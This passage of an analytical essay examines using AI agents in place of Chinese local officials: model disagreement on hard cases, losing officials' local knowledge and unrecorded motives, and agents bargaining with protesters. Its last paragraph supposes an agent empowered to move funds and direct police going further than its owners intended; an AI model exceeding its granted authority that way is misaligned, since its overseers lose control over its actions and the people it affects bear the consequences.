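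Using several different models would reduce the risk, but by an uncertain amount. When Simpson and colleagues tested four configurations of leading models on 20 very hard insurance cases, one got everything right and the other three all failed the same case. But on contract-breaking, models from different companies disagreed almost totally. Mixing models might therefore help least with the gaps in logic that they share. Where they disagree, a vendor's livelihood could depend on which model her county bought.

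### Learning exceptions from the officials they replace

Agents learn when to make exceptions mainly from people, through the text they train on and the examples that engineers add later. If agents take over most decisions, officials stop producing new examples, even though conditions keep changing as factories close and people find new ways to earn a living.

The main difficulty is preserving officials' local knowledge, rather than collecting enough examples of their decisions. If Beijing kept 1 percent of its hotline's work orders for officials to decide without help, it would collect 94,000 human decisions a year, far more than the few hundred explanations in the fine-tuning experiment. But it would have to keep enough officials to make those decisions, and officials who saw only a scattered sample of cases on a screen would lose their local knowledge. Their decisions would gradually come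 to resemble those of the lay people in the experiment.

A more serious problem is that officials don't record the reasons for their best exceptions. Posner calls a related difficulty the paradox of the official story. Models learn from published judgments, which give formal legal justifications and omit judges' other motives. County officials also leave out their motives, especially where exceptions are illegal. If an official let forty vendors stay because she was afraid of a fight, her file would omit that reason. It probably records that she inspected the street and found the pavement clear, so a model trained on it would learn that the street had no vendors.

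The centre could ask officials to write down their real reasons and promise not to punish them. But officials who had been taking weekly payments from vendors would also submit explanations, citing hardship and public order just as convincingly.

Cheap AI tools could also help people apply their local knowledge directly. People's Daily reports that a local official in Miyun, a district of Beijing, used AI to write a flood-control program in about a month for just over 20 yuan. The program tracks rainfall, landslide risks and the relocation of residents. Unlike the designers of the Dutch student-grant software, the official presumably knew the area and the people the program would affect. But state media select such stories because they turned out well, and a central government that wants the same rules everywhere may not tolerate thousands of programs written by local officials.

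### Making a deal

To settle the toy factory dispute, the subdistrict official had to know when to bend a rule, find out whom the workers trusted and get them to accept 70 percent of their wages. An agent could do some of this well. It could look up the landlord, estimate what the machines would sell for and message each worker separately to ask what they would accept. It could also pay them by phone before they left the road, which is more convincing than a promise.

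A language-model agent would have trouble with the part of the official's work that depends on her standing. She could tell the quiet supervisor that she would lose her own job if the deal fell through, and he could judge from her face whether to believe her. She could also find him again the next morning. An agent has no job to lose, and the workers would know that whoever controls it could cancel its promises overnight.

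The central leadership has its own reason to keep a person bargaining with protesters. When an official breaks three rules to clear a road, the leadership can praise her privately, ignore what she did or dismiss her. A language-model agent used nationwide acts for the leadership, so its deals are harder to disown. Workers in other counties would also learn that the same software governs them, and could reasonably expect the same 70 percent settlement if they blocked a road. Officials' bargains already encourage imitation, but each new group of protesters has to find out whether its own official is as generous.

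To make such deals, an agent would need permission to spend money meant for something else and to tell the police to stand back. It might then go further than its owners intended. A ruler who turned to software because his officials bent rules without permission would have to decide how much of that freedom to give an agent working in every county at once.
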